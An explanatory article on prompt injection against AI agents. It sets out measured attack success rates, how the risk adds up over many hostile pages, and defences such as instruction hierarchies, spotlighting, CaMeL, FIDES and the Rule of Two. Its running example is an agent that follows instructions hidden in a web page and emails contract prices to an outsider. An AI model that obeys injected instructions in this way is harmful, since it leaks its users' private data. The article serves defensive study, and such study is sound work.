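Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a single-turn attack could achieve, since participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker rarely has this information. But the rates may be too low in other ways. Attacks counted only if they were concealed, which excluded many harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. The averages also include every failed first guess, while a criminal could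 test an attack privately and publish only a version that works.

When researchers reran successful attacks, at least half of those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again. The 44 rerun attacks that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would therefore do best to develop the attack against a strong model.

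### Figures from developers' system cards

Developers publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These figures come from accounts of Anthropic's cards for 2026 by VentureBeat, by the agency Digital Applied (2026) and by *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one card:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
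| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show why a success rate means little without the setting and the number of attempts. The model resisted every attack in one environment, but in another a persistent attacker usually found a way through. The attacks in the two coding tests may also have differed in strength, so the results of 0% for Opus 4.6 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 do not show that the newer model is less resistant.

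Newer models have improved on some of the same tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, whose rate stayed near zero even with 100 attempts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. However, a low success rate for known attacks is weaker evidence about new ones. CAISI argues that security tests need to keep changing because attackers adapt their methods to each target.

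Other agents did far worse in tests from the same summer. In StakeBench, indirect injections succeeded between 41.67% and 68.16% of the time against two web agents that shopped for users. The agent often still recommended an acceptable product, so a user would have little reason to suspect an attack, but a competing seller lost the sale. The high success rates may partly reflect how small a change the attacker needed.

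### A 1% success rate over many pages

The risk from hostile pages adds up in the same way as the risk of malicious search results for coding agents. If each hostile page succeeds 1% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

or 87%. The 200 pages are only the hostile ones. If one page in a thousand is hostile, a firm whose agents open 10,000 pages a day would reach that number in 20 days.

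Results are independent if knowing the result for one page doesn't change the probability of success on another. Independence is unlikely if the pages contain the same attack. Suppose all 200 pages are copies of one text, and there is a 1% chance that the text works on this model every time and a 99% chance that it never does. The chance of at least one success is then 1%, however many copies the agent reads. If the pages instead contain 20 different attacks, on ten pages each, and each attack independently has the same 1% chance of always working and otherwise never works, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

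Attackers reuse their work. In the contest, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain repeats of the same one.

The attempts against Opus 4.6 were not independent. If they had been, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given a 79% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. In Anthropic's test it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and almost every attack failed in others.

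An attacker can also reach many agents with one page. If 10,000 agents read a page that has a 1% chance of working on each, the attacker can expect about 100 successes on average. That average holds even if the agents' outcomes are correlated, but if all the agents use the same model, the actual result may be much closer to all or nothing.

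## Defences against hidden instructions

In the paper-price example, the firm's agent read a web page, followed the instructions hidden in it and emailed contract prices to an outsider. A developer could train the model to ignore such instructions, or screen out the page before the model reads it. The developer could also build the harness so that text from a page cannot trigger an email, or deny the agent access to the contracts.

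### Training the model to rank instructions

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. The model trains on examples where instructions from different levels conflict, and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. It should use the prices on a web page but ignore a command on that page to email those prices.

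SecAlign, published in 2025, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input $x$, which contains a user's request and a document with an injected instruction. The good answer $y_w$ carries out only the user's request, and the bad answer $y_l$ follows the injection. Training of this type, called preference optimisation, commonly minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

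where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the model in training and its frozen copy, as in Search-R1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the copy to write the good answer and less likely to write the bad one.

Neither method needs an extra model call when the agent runs. But the model learns only a tendency, and attackers can look for exceptions. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, note that adaptive attacks work against such models even when the attacker can see only their output. Zorz reports a case in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, perhaps because many of the examples repeated the same attack.

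According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The model therefore failed 287 times as often against indirect injections, the kind a search agent meets. The two tests may differ in difficulty, and neither figure measures how well the model would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

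A model that ignores an injected instruction may still rely on the rest of the page. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, doubt that it should, because someone has probably tampered with the source. They propose that the model first list the instructions it intends to follow. The harness would then trace each one to its source in the context and block any that came from a web page. This would also identify pages to distrust, but it works only if the model lists its intentions faithfully.

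### Marking retrieved text as data

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft researchers, changes the retrieved text instead of the model. The harness might put a special character between the words of a search result, so that "paper prices rose" becomes "paper^prices^rose", and tell the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Ordinary markers at the start and end of a page are weaker, because an attacker can write a fake end marker and put instructions after it.

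A developer can add spotlighting to any model in an afternoon, but the marks take up tokens and may make the text harder for a small model to read. They only help the model recognise where the text came from, so a persuasive enough injection can still work.

### Screening results before the model reads them

A classifier can check each page for signs of an injection and drop the suspicious ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests looking for text that resembles instructions, unexpected encodings, and data that doesn't fit the format of its source. Such classifiers are often small and need little compute. They do not make the agent's model more resistant, so an injection that gets past the classifier can have its full effect.

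Hostile pages are rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose the firm's agents open 10,000 pages a day, ten of them hostile. If the classifier catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it flags an average of 9.5 hostile pages and 99.9 harmless ones a day, so about 91% of the pages it removes are harmless. It also misses an average of one hostile page every two days. Jacob and colleagues write that many existing detectors raise too many false alarms to be practical.

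The harmless pages that the classifier removes may be useful. A coding agent, for example, needs to read installation guides, which consist mostly of instructions. Attackers also change their methods, so developers have to keep retraining the classifier. Defences tested only on a fixed set of attacks have generally looked stronger than they are.

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) contrasts screening, which judges text by its content, with provenance tracking, in which the harness labels text by its source. The harness labels everything a search tool returns as untrusted and doesn't let untrusted text trigger a sensitive action such as sending an email.

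### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines provenance tracking with a plan that the agent cannot change after it starts reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its parts. Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the notice period in the Ashdown Paper contract and email it to Lena, the firm's lawyer, whose address the employee supplies. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

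1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no documents. It writes a short program:

```
contract = search_files("Ashdown Paper supply contract")
notice   = reader("What is the notice period?", contract)
send_email(to="lena@firm.example", body=notice)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the contract with tags recording where the text came from and who may read it.
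3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the contract and extracts the notice period. The interpreter stores this under the name `notice`, with tags carried over from the contract. The planning model never sees it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a rule. For example, the address must come from the user, and the recipient must have permission to read the contents. Lena meets both conditions, so the email goes out.

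If the contract contains hidden instructions to send the firm's prices to an outsider, the second model may try to follow them, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `notice`. The injection cannot add a second email or change the address, though it can still make the model return the wrong notice period, which Lena would then receive.

When a program combines two pieces of text, their tags combine too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for a related Microsoft system called FIDES:

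$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

Suppose only Lena and Martin are allowed to read a contract, and only Lena and Omar are allowed to read a staff file. An email that draws on both may then be sent only to Lena. Anyone who could have altered either document could have influenced the email.

The protection depends on the rules, which are hard to write well. Xiang and colleagues examine a payment rule that CaMeL uses, which requires that the recipient come from the user and have permission to see the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill. If a user asks it to repay Joe for flowers from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price online. The rule checks who receives the money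 but not the amount, so a planted page could inflate the payment.

CaMeL needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works with commercial models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python for plans, because some Python features make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

### How many tasks survive the rules

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time, but it hides untrusted results behind variable names. If the model opens one of these variables, the harness treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks sensitive actions from then on. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The second column counts successful injections, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the third averages the four settings without an attack:

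| System | Successful injections | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 50.0% |

The rules stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent could complete. Hiding untrusted text raised the completion rate by about eight points, because the agent could do more before the rules blocked it. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate was 16 points higher than that of the ordinary agent with rules. The rules should block some of the lost tasks, such as reading a file and carrying out any instructions in it.

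The absence of successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so their labels fit the attacks exactly. A firm would have to decide which of its data to distrust without knowing where an attack might come from. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much hiding text reduces task completion. The introduction gives a drop of only 6.3% with the rules off, while the GPT-4o results show a drop of 23.7 points.

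### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six:

| Pattern | What the agent does | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the agent, if it is in the results |
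| Plan then execute | Fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model read each document and return a restricted answer | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads with another that has no tools | Change the text that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | Writes a program before reading anything, as CaMeL does | Change values that the program uses |
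| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's prompt before processing results | Affect the answer, if it is in the results |

The last pattern guards mainly against instructions in the user's own prompt, which may include text pasted from a website. The action selector is the safest against hostile documents, but it can't use what it finds to answer questions. Map-reduce suits a search through many similar files. For example, if an agent is collecting this month's invoices, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to list it wrongly as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

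Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining design patterns and building agents for specific jobs. They think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. An agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change something. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting a file.

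A web research agent could meet the rule by running in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. For the price comparison, it could search the web first, then give up external communication before opening the firm's contracts. Any hidden instructions would still be in its context, but it couldn't send the prices out. The employee would have to say at the start which grades of paper the firm buys, because the agent couldn't look this up in the contracts and then return to the web.

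The Rule of Two is much easier to apply than CaMeL because nobody has to tag individual pieces of data. It is also cruder, and Meta gives no test results for it. The rule applies to one session at a time, so it misses instructions that persist in an agent's stored memory. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent false information in the agent's answer.

### Why search agents are harder to protect

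An agent often has to read one result before it can decide what to do next, but a fixed plan prevents it from changing course. This does not rule out every search with several steps. For the question about who ran purchasing when the firm signed with Ashdown Paper, a CaMeL-style plan could be:

```
contract = search_files("Ashdown Paper original contract")
date     = reader("When did both parties sign?", contract)
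notices  = search_files("head of purchasing " + date)
name     = reader("Who held the post on " + date + "?", notices)
```

The planning model never receives the date, but the program can still insert it into the second search because the need for a date was predictable.

Suppose the first search finds only a letter explaining that a subsidiary signed the contract and keeps its own archive. An ordinary agent would search that archive next. The fixed program has no such step, and the planning model can't add one because it has not seen the letter. If the harness showed the planning model the letter, the agent could continue, but an attacker could then also write a letter that sends the agent somewhere else.

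Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or a change to the rules, according to a count cited by Xiang and colleagues, so scores on the benchmark probably overstate how well a fixed plan would work for a search agent.

A plan can include branches for different outcomes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model wrote instructions in advance for situations such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

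Planned branches probably help less with research, because a model can more easily predict that a website will show a cookie banner than what an unknown document will say. False content can still determine which planned branch the agent takes.

### Letting a little information through

One compromise is to pass some of the reading model's findings to the planning model, but not as free text. Jacob and colleagues allow only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three. An attacker can still make an answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. Many small answers could together encode a message, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

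They tested three agents with and without this restriction, using GPT-4o for the first two and GPT-5.2 for the third:

| Agent | Tasks completed, without and with | Attack success, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Arranging meetings by email | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The shopping agent's reading model reduced each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The planning model received only the median scores and the number of reviews. The meeting agent's planning model received a list of proposed time slots. Neither agent performed measurably worse, because a few numbers or fixed choices were enough for its task.

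The bug-fixing agent solved 42 fewer of its 180 problems. Its planning model received file numbers, line numbers and a category for the bug, but not the user's description of what went wrong. Open-ended research is probably more like bug fixing than like arranging a meeting. In the Ashdown case, a developer could supply a fixed list of the firm's subsidiaries, and the reading model could pick the one that signed the contract, but nobody could write such a list for everything an agent might find on the web.

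Other proposals restrict the feedback differently. FIDES can also pass a yes-or-no answer to its planning model, although Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the tests above. *Kaer* (2026) lets a planner revise its plan when a step fails, but describes the failure using only conditions that the developer fixed in advance. If the condition were "document not found", the planner could try another archive without reading any text from the failed step.

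Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write a small checking program before the agent reads a page. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the relevant table cell. This would keep instructions out, but the number could still be false. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method.

### Access rights, websites and links

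A developer can also limit the damage a hijacked agent could do. The agent should search with the user's access rights, so that a clerk's question returns only documents the clerk could open. If the agent uses an administrator's account for everyone, an injection could reach the whole company's files through any employee's request.

The user's rights are still often too broad for the task. A purchasing manager may open every supplier contract, so the paper-price attack could succeed without breaking any access rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the agent at most the user's rights, and fewer where possible. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, according to Fortune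 (2025).

Disabling unneeded tools also helps. In one defence that Costa and colleagues tested, the model chose the tools it needed before it read any data, and the harness disabled the rest. This lowered successful injections from 152 to 20. It cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task requires, such as the email tool when the user asks the agent to email a summary to a colleague.

Hosted search tools can limit searches to approved domains. *IPI-proxy* (2026) points out that this gives less protection when outsiders can write on an approved site, for example in a wiki or a comment field.

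Outgoing links need separate limits because they can leak private data. Meta suggests that an agent with private data should open only addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that it has written itself. This would stop the agent from leaking a contract price by adding it to the end of an address, but it would also stop the agent from guessing the address of a page that its search engine had missed.

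### Asking the user

The harness can ask the user to approve an action before it happens. In the paper-price attack, the employee would have seen a request to email contract prices to an unfamiliar address and could have refused it. Approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to understand, such as paying a bill or sending a message outside the firm.

People stop reading approval requests if they see too many. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about once every 50 working days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists blind approval as one way its own rule can fail.

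Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. A computer command can look harmless to someone who isn't a programmer, and an email can contain hidden characters. Long messages are even harder to check through a voice assistant. The approval request should therefore show the exact recipient and content, and preferably where each came from. A system like CaMeL can show this because it already tracks the source of every value. It can also ask for approval only when an action breaks a rule, so the user has fewer requests to read.

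Some decisions need human judgment, however good the model is. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a software bug report that tells the reader to download and run a program to reproduce the fault. The instruction is relevant to the task, and a human developer might follow it. Whether an agent should follow it too depends on how much risk the firm accepts.

### Whether the problem can be solved

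In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data. The agency warned that this class of weakness may never be fully mitigated and advised organisations to focus on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

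OpenAI made a similar concession the same month in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* notes that the company was still optimistic that it could keep reducing the real-world risk by responding quickly. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses, so that it can fix them before criminals exploit them. This can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but a search that finds no new weakness does not prove that none exists.

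Meta called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in October 2025, but presented the Rule of Two as necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Much of the apparent disagreement between the NCSC and researchers who report attack rates of zero comes from their different definitions of a solution. The NCSC warns about models that read instructions and data together. Jacob and colleagues accept that an injection can manipulate their reading model, but they prevent that model from choosing the agent's actions. This prevents hijacking in tasks that fit their restrictions, but it does not prevent false information. It also does not work for an agent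 that must read any page on the web and decide freely what to do next.

For agents of that kind, Xiang and colleagues accept that security can't be completely guaranteed, because some security decisions require a model's judgement. They aim to make simple attacks fail and successful ones difficult, and point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails. The comparison is reasonable for a single agent, but less so for thousands that run on the same model, because the same page could deceive them all.
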